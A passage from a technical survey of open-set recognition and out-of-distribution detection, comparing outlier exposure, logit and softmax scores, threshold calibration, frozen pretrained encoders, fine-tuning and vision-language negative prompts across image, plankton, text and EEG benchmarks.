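Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) compared cross-entropy, reciprocal points with generated images, and outlier exposure on small and large datasets in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. For the small datasets, they trained a ResNet-18 and scored images by the maximum logit. Outlier exposure had the highest average AUROC on four open-set benchmarks, at 0.936, followed by reciprocal points at 0.923 and cross-entropy at 0.903. Its lead was larger when the unknown images came from six other datasets, where the averages were 0.986, 0.951 and 0.944 in the same order.

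Even here, outlier exposure did not help on TinyImageNet, which has the most classes of the four datasets. Outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.802, below cross-entropy at 0.813 and reciprocal points at 0.848.

The large tests used a ResNet-50 and the Semantic Shift Benchmark. Wang and colleagues tried two sources of known unknowns: Places, a dataset of scenes, and YFCC15M, a large collection of web photographs. The table gives AUROCs for the hard unknown classes:

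| Training | ImageNet | Birds | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.751 | 0.793 | 0.822 | 0.826 |
| Reciprocal points | 0.746 | 0.755 | 0.836 | 0.777 |
| Outlier exposure, Places | 0.756 | 0.738 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
| Outlier exposure, YFCC15M | 0.726 | 0.703 | 0.713 | 0.666 |

Cross-entropy had an average AUROC of 0.841 over the easy and hard sets of all four datasets, compared with 0.810 for outlier exposure with Places and 0.742 with YFCC15M. The paper reports lower averages for outlier exposure, 0.808 and 0.711, which do not match its individual results. Several figures for cross-entropy and reciprocal points are almost identical to those in the 2021 paper, which shares an author, so the results are not an independent replication.

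On ImageNet, the largest dataset, outlier exposure with Places images slightly beat cross-entropy on both the easy and the hard set, so "struggles at scale" doesn't quite describe the method. It did badly on birds, cars and aircraft, where training on photographs of kitchens or beaches does little to help the network tell one species or model from another.

Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation. In the small tests, the known unknowns activated the networks much as the test unknowns did, so the networks had trained on examples similar to those in the test. In the large tests, Places and YFCC15M overlapped less with the test unknowns. Magnitude collapse may also have contributed, but this comparison doesn't separate the two causes.

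### Dog breeds against trucks and foxes

In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin and colleagues varied the unknown classes while closed-set accuracy stayed almost constant. They trained ResNet-50s from scratch on parts of ImageNet. In the first protocol, the known classes are dog breeds, the known unknowns are other four-legged animals, and the unknowns include devices, vehicles and food. In the second, the known classes and the known unknowns are both breeds of hunting dog, and the unknowns are other four-legged animals.

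With ordinary training on the known classes, accuracy was 67.8% in the first protocol and 68.3% in the second. The maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.969 against devices, vehicles and food, but only 0.852 against the animals.

The first protocol shows the same thing with a single network. Cross-entropy training ignored the known unknowns, so the other animals were also unfamiliar classes to this network. Its AUROC was 0.860 against them and 0.969 against devices, vehicles and food. A network with a given closed-set accuracy can therefore be very good or fairly poor at rejecting unknowns, depending on what they are.

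In the second protocol, training with the entropic loss made the network better at rejecting the dog classes it had trained on as known unknowns, but not new animals such as foxes. AUROC at test time rose from 0.732 to 0.924 against those dog classes and fell from 0.852 to 0.829 against the new animals.

Bisgin and colleagues argue strongly against using AUROC for this task, and their results illustrate why. In the first protocol, the maximum logit had a higher AUROC than OpenMax (0.969 against 0.920). But a cautious system would use thresholds that let in very few unknown images. When the thresholds let in only one in a thousand, the network accepted and correctly named 27.9% of known images with OpenMax and 14.2% with the maximum logit.

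Those strict thresholds reject many known images when unknowns resemble known classes. In the second protocol, with a maximum logit threshold that accepted 1% of unknown images, the network accepted and correctly classified 28.0% of known images, compared with 68.3% classified correctly without rejection.

### The maximum logit's record

Across these studies, the advantage of the maximum logit over softmax confidence ranges from large to negative. The figures are AUROCs, and the last row comes from the tests of PostMax and GHOST:

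| Test | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| Six standard benchmarks, average | 0.928 | 0.946 |
| Dog breeds against devices, vehicles and food | 0.881 | 0.969 |
| Hunting dogs against other animals | 0.773 | 0.852 |
| Birds, hard | 0.794 | 0.793 |
| ImageNet, hard, ResNet-50 | 0.750 | 0.751 |
| ImageNet, hard, ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The large gains with dogs fit the beagle example. Many breeds look alike, so several known classes get high logits for the same photograph, which lowers softmax confidence even for familiar dogs. The maximum logit doesn't depend on the other classes' logits, so it avoids this problem. In ConvNeXtV2-H, however, unknown images have longer feature vectors, which makes the maximum logit perform worse than softmax confidence.

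Wang and colleagues still conclude that scores sensitive to magnitude work best at scale. For networks trained with cross-entropy, the evidence comes mainly from a task other than detecting unknown classes. On unknown classes of birds and ImageNet objects, softmax confidence and the maximum logit both had an average AUROC of 0.807. The maximum logit did better on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other artistic versions of *known* classes. Its AUROC for telling the artworks from ordinary photographs was 0.867, compared with 0.805 for softmax confidence.

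In open set recognition, a painting of a dog should still get the label "dog", so a score that separates paintings from photographs more sharply is more likely to reject images it should accept.

### How small benchmarks misled the field

The standard tests made methods look both better and more different from one another than they were. *OpenOOD* (2022), a collection of benchmarks, lists four common open-set tests, and three of them have 20 known classes or fewer. With so few classes, ordinary training does little to make an encoder learn detailed features, and special training can help more.

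The unknowns were also often easy to detect. Bisgin and colleagues point out that known and unknown classes in small datasets tend to look quite different, and that some researchers used random noise as an unknown class. When the unknowns come from another dataset, a network may be able to detect them without recognising anything new about the objects. Wang and colleagues found that images of house numbers produced unusual activations in the early layers of a CIFAR-10 network. Activations for held-out CIFAR-10 classes were much like those for known classes in the early layers and differed only in later ones.

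Unequal baselines exaggerated the progress. New methods used their own training schedules, image augmentation and sometimes larger networks, while the softmax baselines came from networks trained for 30 epochs. Many papers did not report closed-set accuracy, so readers could not tell whether a method improved rejection or simply produced a better classifier. Results also vary with the choice of known classes. On TinyImageNet, the standard deviation of AUROC across five splits ranged from 0.014 to 0.030 depending on the method, and many of the claimed improvements are smaller than that.

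Finally, AUROC let researchers avoid choosing a threshold in advance, the step at which PostMax fell behind softmax confidence in the test on Hiera-H.

### Where higher accuracy stops helping

Vaze and colleagues noticed that the link between accuracy and rejection looked weaker at very high accuracies. They could not tell whether it really weakens there or whether AUROC was too close to its maximum to show a pattern.

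Later results suggest that there is a real limit to how much a better closed-set classifier helps detect unknowns that resemble known classes. ConvNeXtV2-H is far larger and more recent than a ResNet-50, but in the table above its AUROCs on the hard ImageNet classes are slightly lower with both scores. The figures come from different papers, so small differences mean little, but they show no sign of the steady improvement found among ResNets in 2021. GHOST raised the AUROC of ConvNeXtV2-H to 0.80 without changing its weights or closed-set accuracy, so the features contained information that neither simple score used.

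Changes to training can also improve accuracy while making rejection worse, or the reverse. When Wang and colleagues added mixup to a CIFAR-10 network, accuracy rose from 95.5% to 95.8%, but the maximum logit's average AUROC against six other datasets fell from 0.944 to 0.866. Its AUROC on the open-set benchmarks stayed about the same (0.903 and 0.907). Van den Bergh and colleagues found that outlier exposure slightly improved AUROC on the third ImageNet protocol but lowered accuracy.

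Wang and colleagues go further and report that accuracy and detection are inversely related on large datasets. Their plot compares only four training setups, two of which are versions of outlier exposure, so it is weak evidence for a general rule, but it does show that the positive correlation depends on which networks one compares. Networks that differ in size or length of training tend to improve on both measures together, while networks trained with different objectives may not.

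A study of plankton provides a more recent example with a current encoder. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, trained a linear classifier on features from DINOv2, a large pretrained encoder whose weights they left unchanged. They used three datasets from different cameras and waters:

| Dataset | Closed-set accuracy | AUROC, softmax confidence | Unknown images with confidence of at least 0.90 |
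|---|---|---|---|
| Marine animals (ZooScan) | 96.6% | 0.916 | 28.0% |
| Marine algae (IFCB) | 96.4% | 0.883 | 50.4% |
| Lake plankton (ZooLake) | 97.6% | 0.893 | 38.5% |

All three classifiers were highly accurate, but confidently assigned between a quarter and a half of the unknown images to known classes. The most accurate one did not have the highest AUROC, although three datasets with different unknowns are too few to measure a correlation. Softmax confidence also beat the energy score on all three datasets. The energy score is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, which is always close to the largest logit, so this is another case where a score sensitive to magnitude had no advantage.

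### A fixed threshold in a changing sea

The plankton study also tested what happens after someone chooses a threshold. Ecologists use these classifiers to estimate how common each species is, so Chen and colleagues measured the error in the estimated shares. They added up the absolute differences between each class's true and estimated share, counting "unknown" as a class, and halved the total. An error of 0.12 means that 12% of the sample would have to move to another category to correct the estimate.

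For the marine animals, they used softmax confidence throughout and chose thresholds on validation images in four ways:

| Rule for choosing the threshold | Average error in shares |
|---|---|
| Accept 95% of known images | 0.135 |
| Maximise F1-score for detecting unknowns | 0.498 |
| Reject 95% of unknown images | 0.695 |
| Minimise the error in shares on simulated samples | 0.119 |

Every row has the same classifier and the same AUROC, yet the largest error is almost six times the smallest. The two worst thresholds rejected so many known animals that common species would have appeared to be dying out. The threshold that maximised the F1-score accepted only 43% of known test images, while the best threshold accepted 92%.

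The third row also shows that a threshold chosen on one set of unknown classes can fail on another. On the test images, rejecting 95% of unknowns would have required rejecting about 31% of known images. An error of 0.695 implies that the threshold chosen on validation images rejected at least twice that share. The unknown classes used for validation were apparently harder to separate from the known ones, so the threshold was far stricter than necessary for the test classes.

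A threshold can also fail when the classes stay the same but the proportion of unknown images changes. Suppose it accepts 95% of known images and 30% of unknown ones. If 100 of 1,000 images are unknown, the system accepts 855 known and 30 unknown images, so about 3% of the accepted images are unknown. If 700 are unknown, it accepts 285 known and 210 unknown images, and that share rises to 42%, even though the AUROC is the same.

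Chen and colleagues produced this effect with simulated samples of 500 images. When the share of unknowns rose from 20% to 40%, the error with a threshold tuned on simulated samples doubled from 0.055 to 0.110. The best threshold for each mix would have kept the error nearly constant, at 0.050 and 0.053. But choosing that threshold requires knowing the mix in advance, and the mix is the missing quantity α in the learnability theorems and in the guarantee based on unlabelled data.

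The dataset's own proportions changed even more, with unknowns rising from 10% of the validation samples to 71% of the test samples, most of them from a single unfamiliar organism. Thresholds tuned on the validation samples did not work well on the test samples. Tuning also failed for a kind of unknown missing from validation. When bubbles and fibres were the only unknowns and made up a fifth of the sample, the tuned threshold had an error of 0.052, compared with 0.040 for the best of the simpler rules.

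## Do large pretrained models remove the difficulty?

Many practitioners now take an encoder pretrained on a broad collection of images, freeze its weights and train only a small classifier for the known classes on its features. The known classes then cannot shape the features, as was also true when engineers designed features by hand. A frozen encoder is therefore the closest thing to a direct test of whether joint learning causes the difficulty.

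In the strip example, suppose the frozen encoder outputs both x₁ and x₂. Training still does not require the classifier to use x₂. If its weight on x₂ starts at zero, the unknown input (1, 5) gets the same logits as the known input (1, 0), and a score computed from the logits fails as it did with joint training. But the features still contain x₂, so a nearest-neighbour score computed from them measures a distance of 5 between (1, 5) and the closest training example.

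Fine-tuning, which trains the encoder further on the known classes, could slowly undo this. If weight decay shrinks the unused response to x₂ by 0.01% per step, the distance falls from 5 to 4.5 after 1,000 steps and to 1.8 after 10,000.

Comparing a pretrained encoder with a network trained from scratch does not isolate the effect of learning features and classifier together, because the two usually also differ in size, training data and objective. If the pretrained encoder is better at rejecting an unknown class, such as raccoons, the millions of extra training images may be the reason. An ideal study would use the same known and unknown classes to compare a network trained from scratch, a frozen encoder, and the same encoder after fine-tuning. Most studies include only one or two of these.

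### Three frozen encoders on CIFAR-10

Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025), in *Open Horizons*, compared three frozen encoders on CIFAR-10. The known classes were airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer and dogs, and the unknown ones were frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Two of the encoders were convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. The third was the image encoder of CLIP, a model that learned from pairs of images and captions. They trained a linear classifier on each encoder's features for 50 passes and tried four rejection scores. The figures are AUROCs:

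| Rejection score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.601 | 0.657 | 0.845 |
| Energy | 0.646 | 0.706 | 0.875 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.481 | 0.491 | 0.877 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.526 | 0.509 | 0.880 |

CLIP did best with every score. The two distance scores were close to chance on the convolutional networks but slightly better than the energy score on CLIP. At a threshold that rejected 95% of unknown images, CLIP with the energy score accepted 62.4% of known images, compared with 15.3% for ResNet-50.

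Yet even CLIP's best result is below the 0.936 that Vaze and colleagues reported in *Open-Set Recognition* for a small network trained from scratch on six CIFAR-10 classes. They averaged over five splits, while Bhatti and colleagues used only one, which pairs cars with trucks and deer with horses. This difference may explain some of the gap. Still, these results provide no evidence that freezing a broad encoder beats careful joint training.

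The ResNet-50 results are also suspiciously poor. In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on a frozen ResNet-50 with all ten CIFAR-10 classes as known, and softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 0.883 against CIFAR-100. They enlarged every image to 224 × 224 pixels, whereas Bhatti and colleagues describe their ResNet-50's input as 32 × 32. CLIP normally takes 224 × 224 images, so image size may explain part of its lead. *Open Horizons* was a class project and includes neither a network trained from scratch nor a fine-tuned encoder.

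### Larger encoders and simpler detectors

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested frozen encoders of different sizes. For images they used DINOv3, a family of vision transformers that learned without class labels. Their simplest detector fits one Gaussian to the features of all the known images together and measures the Mahalanobis distance from its average. It doesn't need to know which known image belongs to which class. The AUROCs below include tests with 200 ImageNet classes as known:

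| Known against unknown | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| ImageNet-200 against ImageNet, hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| ImageNet-200 against NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |

Features learned without labels did much worse in the label blindness tests, where the encoders were trained only on images from the known classes. How broad the training data is therefore seems to matter more than whether the training uses labels.

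Barkley and colleagues also tried a more elaborate detector, ReSCOPED, which trains a small diffusion model on the frozen features. The diffusion model estimates s(z), the gradient of the log density at the feature vector z, and the detector computes

$$T(z)=\frac{\lVert s(z)\rVert^2}{-\operatorname{Tr}\,\nabla s(z)}$$

For a standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions, s(z) = −z and the denominator is 1,000, so T is about 1 for typical known inputs. T is only about 0.25 for the earlier example of an unknown class with half the spread, which the density score failed to detect. ReSCOPED would reject this class because it rejects values of T that are unusually high or low compared with those of known inputs.

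With the small encoder, the simple Gaussian averaged 0.707 on the two ImageNet tests, compared with 0.614 for the other detector. With the large encoder, the two detectors were almost equal, at 0.887 and 0.882. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as the encoder improves.

For CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the unknown ones, results from several studies give a rough comparison with training from scratch. The first row comes from the tests by Meinke and colleagues:

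| Encoder | Training | Rejection score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | From scratch on CIFAR-100 | Softmax confidence | 0.777 |
| ResNet-50 | On ImageNet with labels, then frozen | Softmax confidence | 0.739 |
| DINO, small | On ImageNet without labels, then frozen | Softmax confidence | 0.733 |
| DINOv3, large | On broad data without labels, then frozen | ReSCOPED | 0.943 |

Freezing does not help by itself, since two of the frozen encoders did slightly worse than the network trained from scratch. The DINOv3 result uses a different encoder and a different score, so the table cannot show which one made the difference. Barkley and colleagues describe 0.943 as close to what large transformers achieve after full fine-tuning. It is also close to the human AUROC of about 0.96 reported in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), for which one of the researchers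 sorted several sets of these images by eye.

### Does fine-tuning erode rejection?

The cleanest comparisons with a fixed encoder come from text. Barkley and colleagues list earlier results for BERT, a language model, on the chatbot requests that SNGP was also tested on. With the encoder frozen, a Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.767. Further training on known requests, in which the model predicts hidden words, raised it to 0.778. Training it instead to distinguish known requests from an auxiliary dataset raised it to 0.812, and doing both raised it to 0.821. Adaptation improved rejection, but neither kind of training uses class labels, so neither trains the encoder to keep only what separates the known classes. Qwen3-4B, a much larger language model, reached 0.903 while frozen.

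*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) follows a language model through five passes of fine-tuning with cross-entropy on class labels:

| Passes | Closed-set accuracy | AUROC, softmax confidence | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 0.739 | 0.829 | 0.927 |
| 3 | 84.2% | 0.749 | 0.867 | 0.934 |
| 5 | 87.2% | 0.794 | 0.872 | 0.927 |

The nearest-neighbour score improved slightly and then returned to its starting value, while the other two scores ended higher. Five passes of joint training did not noticeably damage the features, though longer training might.

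Full fine-tuning had far worse results in some tests on images of eyes. *A Systematic Failure Analysis of Vision Foundation Models* (2026) covers systems that must tell a real iris from an imitation, such as a printed photograph, under conditions absent from training. It compares frozen encoders with two kinds of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and trains small additions to them. The figures are error rates at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common, so lower is better and 50% is chance:

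| Test condition | Encoder | Frozen | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different dataset | DINOv2 | 18.0% | 4.8% | 49.8% |
| Different dataset | DINOv3 | 14.3% | 2.3% | 50.0% |
| Eye pathology | DINOv3 | 50.0% | 39.3% | 50.0% |
| Trained on infrared, tested on visible light | DINOv3 | 42.3% | 44.0% | 21.0% |

On a different dataset, LoRA cut the error of both frozen encoders by more than two thirds, while full fine-tuning left them no better than chance. Large changes to the weights may have destroyed useful features. But error rates this close to 50% could also mean that training failed, and full fine-tuning gave DINOv3 its best result in the infrared test. The task also differs from open set recognition, because the system only has to separate real eyes from fake ones.

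Fine-tuning therefore does not always make a model worse at rejecting unknown classes. How much the encoder changes and which data it is fine-tuned on seem to matter more than whether it changes at all.

### Unknown classes that appeared in pretraining

Pretrained encoders may also give good results because the "unknown" class was in their pretraining data. A network pretrained on ImageNet has learned from photographs of a thousand classes, and DINOv3 and CLIP have learned from far larger collections, which very probably include raccoons. If such an encoder helps to reject a raccoon, it may be because it already represents raccoons well. That is useful in practice, but it is weak evidence that the system would reject a kind of object absent from the pretraining data.

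Miyai and colleagues tested this directly. Their encoders had all been pretrained on ImageNet-1k, some with labels and some without. They then trained linear classifiers on CIFAR-100 and used new photographs from 30 ImageNet classes as unknowns. CIFAR-10, whose small images look less like the pretraining data, served as a comparison. The figures are AUROCs:

| Encoder | Pretraining | CIFAR-10, softmax confidence | 30 ImageNet classes, softmax confidence | 30 ImageNet classes, nearest neighbour |
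|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | With labels | 0.739 | 0.800 | 1.000 |
| ResNet-50 (MoCo v2) | Without labels | 0.692 | 0.492 | 1.000 |
| Small vision transformer | With labels | 0.757 | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Small vision transformer (DINO) | Without labels | 0.733 | 0.566 | 1.000 |

Softmax confidence rejected the ImageNet classes more easily than CIFAR-10 after labelled pretraining, but much less easily after unlabelled pretraining. Miyai and colleagues explain that labelled pretraining groups each ImageNet class into a compact cluster, which usually lies outside the regions of the new known classes. Without labels, the photographs of a class stay scattered, and some fall inside a known class's region. Exposure to the unknown classes during pretraining can therefore make rejection look better or worse.

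CLIP had the same weakness. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, a linear classifier on CLIP's features was more accurate on those classes than one on an encoder pretrained with labels (82.4% against 80.3%), but much worse at separating them from unknown ImageNet classes (AUROC of 0.680 against 0.934).

The scores in the nearest-neighbour column may be inflated. Miyai and colleagues enlarged CIFAR's tiny images to the same size as the ImageNet photographs, so blur alone could distinguish the known images from the unknown ones. Barkley and colleagues avoided this in their CIFAR tests by first shrinking all images to 32 × 32. Miyai and colleagues also report a fairer test, with Caltech-101, a set of larger photographs, as the known classes. In that test, switching from softmax confidence to the nearest-neighbour score raised MoCo's AUROC from 0.854 to 0.964. The features held information about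 the unknowns that the linear classifier did not use, as in the strip.

A more direct control is to remove the unknown classes from the pretraining data. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) compares a ResNet-50 pretrained on all of ImageNet with one pretrained without classes, such as desks, that later appeared as new ones. Performance differed only marginally. *OpenPatch* (2023) reports a similar test on three-dimensional shapes, where removing every class related to the known or unknown ones lowered results slightly. In both cases, removing classes also made the pretraining dataset smaller, which may explain even these small drops. Repeating the experiment with CLIP or DINOv3 would mean retraining them on enormous datasets.

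Other researchers try to avoid the overlap. Vaze and colleagues pretrained on photographs of places, and Lang and colleagues trained from scratch.

*Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026) makes overlap less of a concern by testing finer distinctions than those between everyday classes. A system has to identify individual dwarf statues, many of them nearly identical, by finding the most similar reference photograph in a frozen encoder's feature space. The test makes a statue unknown by removing all its reference photographs. The same 1,691 queries serve as both known and unknown inputs, so the two groups do not differ in camera or background.

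When the score was similarity to the closest statue, the AUROC was 0.806 for CLIP, 0.896 for DINOv2 and 0.926 for DINOv3. Using the margin in similarity between the two closest statues raised the AUROC to 0.927 for DINOv2 and 0.959 for DINOv3. At a threshold that accepted 90% of known statues, DINOv3 with the margin accepted 7.7% of unknown ones. The encoders were not trained to tell these known statues apart, so features not fitted to the known classes can support rejection even among close lookalikes.

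### Image-text models choose from a list

CLIP can classify images without training on the known classes. It converts the image into a vector, puts each class name in a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" and converts that into a vector too, then chooses the name whose vector is most similar to the image's. Because users can change the list of names at will, the survey *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) calls CLIP an "open-set" model.

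Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues disagree in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024). They point out that the list of class names is finite, so classification still relies on the assumption that the right answer is on it. Suppose the list contains only "dog", "bird" and "frog", and a raccoon photograph has similarities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.19 to them. CLIP multiplies the similarities by about 100 before softmax, so "dog" gets a probability of 0.99. If someone adds "raccoon" to the list and its similarity is 0.31, "raccoon" gets a probability above 0.99.

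Six large pretrained models each classified 50,000 ImageNet photographs twice, once with all 1,000 class names and once with the correct name missing. In the second test every available name is wrong, so the model should reject the image. CLIP classified 62.1% of the photographs correctly when the correct name was included. Its features identified the class in those photographs, so its errors on them in the second test cannot be due to the encoder discarding that information.

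Softmax confidence separated correct answers from these errors with an AUROC of 0.797 for CLIP and 0.839 for LanguageBind, the most accurate model. These figures are higher than an ordinary AUROC would be, because the test leaves out known images that the model misnamed. At a threshold that kept 95% of CLIP's correct answers, only 46.2% of the accepted answers were correct, so CLIP accepted about 69% of the images whose name was missing.

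Raw similarity did worse than softmax confidence, at 0.722 for CLIP. Raw similarity corresponds to the maximum logit, which usually does better than softmax confidence. That advantage may be missing here because cosine similarity ignores feature magnitude. More accurate image-text classifiers tended to be better at rejecting unknown classes, but Miller and colleagues found no clear link between accuracy and rejection in object detectors built on such models.

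### Adding negative words

One remedy is to add "negative" entries to the list and reject any image that matches one of them best. Miller and colleagues tried random strings such as "braxl" and random vectors. The table shows the effect of 2,500 random strings. The last two columns give the area under the precision-recall curve:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Images wrongly named before | Images wrongly named after | Area before | Area after |
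|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1% | 57.3% | 50,000 | 35,092 | 0.715 | 0.728 |
| ALIGN | 65.2% | 61.2% | 50,000 | 37,738 | 0.747 | 0.746 |
| ImageBind | 76.8% | 68.4% | 50,000 | 22,872 | 0.791 | 0.846 |
| LanguageBind | 78.5% | 69.1% | 50,000 | 21,230 | 0.807 | 0.854 |

The negatives removed many errors, but they also drew matches from known images and lowered each model's accuracy by 4 to 10 points. For CLIP and ALIGN, the area under the curve hardly changed. Miller and colleagues found that in some models the negatives mostly caught low-confidence errors, which a threshold would have rejected anyway.

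The area under the curve can also be misleading. With 2,500 random vectors, SigLIP's area rose from 0.762 to 0.901, but its accuracy fell from 75.7% to 21.1%. The object detector Detic had an area of 1.000 with 100 random vectors because it kept only 371 of its 14,670 correct detections and made no errors on those.

Listing every possible noun does not solve the problem either. When Miller and colleagues added names related to the ImageNet classes, both accuracy and rejection got worse, because each new name is another label the model can wrongly choose.

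Other researchers train the negatives instead of drawing them at random. *Enhancing Vision-Language Few-Shot Adaptation with Negative Learning* (2024) describes two such methods: CLIPN, which trains a separate text encoder for "no", and LSN, which learns negative prompts. The paper traces the idea back to reciprocal points. Both methods still depend on what CLIP's image features distinguish.

Later tests suggest that these features are weak on fine distinctions. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that, on one fine-grained test set, a CLIP-based method accepted 29.9% of unknown images and a nearest-neighbour score on DINOv2 features accepted 17.2%, with thresholds set to accept 95% of known images. CLIP was also the weakest of the three encoders on the dwarf statues. A likely reason is that CLIP's training captions rarely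 mention the details that distinguish similar classes.

Newer vision-language models do not always recognise unfamiliar concepts better than older ones. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found this in *What Remains OOD?*, which tested 37 models on 560 concepts in seven categories. All 37 did worse on a harder subset. However, the benchmark measures whether a model recognises a concept, and a model that fails to recognise something may still name it confidently.

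Multimodal language models answer questions about images in free text, so they can at least reply that something is new. In *TAMEing the Open-World Personalization*, Hong, Lang and colleagues (2026) study assistants that have to remember a user's own pets and belongings. They argue that earlier assistants were closed-set because the user had to register each new pet or object by hand. Their system retrieves the most similar stored items, gives more weight to recent memories, and asks the language model whether the new photograph shows one of those items or something new.

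If the model mistakes a new cat for a stored one, it adds false facts to the stored cat's record. If it mistakes a stored cat for a new one, it splits that cat's record in two. Hong and colleagues expect the second error often enough that their system periodically compares all its records to look for pairs to merge.

### Seizures instead of photographs

Web images cover most everyday objects, so data that is rare on the web is a harder test of pretraining. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG). A model must name the type of an epileptic seizure from 15 seconds of recording, or reject the recording if the type is unknown.

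Their encoder had been pretrained without labels on 10,000 EEG recordings. They froze most of it and fine-tuned 17.3% of its parameters, including a new classifier. Four common seizure types were available as known classes and four rare types were always unknown. In each round they also left one common type out of training, which gave a second kind of unknown. The AUROCs are averages over four rounds and three random splits of the patients:

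| Rejection score | Rare types | Left-out common type |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.662 | 0.544 |
| Energy | 0.642 | 0.583 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.634 | 0.561 |
| Maximum logit | 0.626 | 0.581 |
| GHOST | 0.594 | 0.575 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.551 | 0.568 |

No score did well, and the best ones differed by no more than the variation between splits. With the Mahalanobis threshold set to let in 5% of the rare types, the system accepted and correctly named only 18.6% of known recordings. Closed-set accuracy was modest, between 55% and 74% across rounds, so poor features for the known classes probably explain part of the failure. There was no network trained from scratch for comparison, so the results do not show whether pretraining helped.

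Any score that relies on familiar features is also a poor fit for two of the common types. Doctors use the labels "focal non-specific" and "generalized non-specific" when nothing in the recording supports a more specific type, so these classes are partly defined by missing features.

Bakhtiarvand and colleagues found little overlap with the pretraining data. Of the 206 patients, 30 appeared in it, but only one of them had a rare seizure type, and it included none of the recordings of rare seizures.

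The effect of familiarity with the patient was harder to rule out. Patients with rare seizure types never appeared in fine-tuning, so a detector could reject their recordings because the patient was new. When the generalized non-specific type was left out, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.60 for new patients but only 0.51 for patients whose other seizures had been used in fine-tuning.
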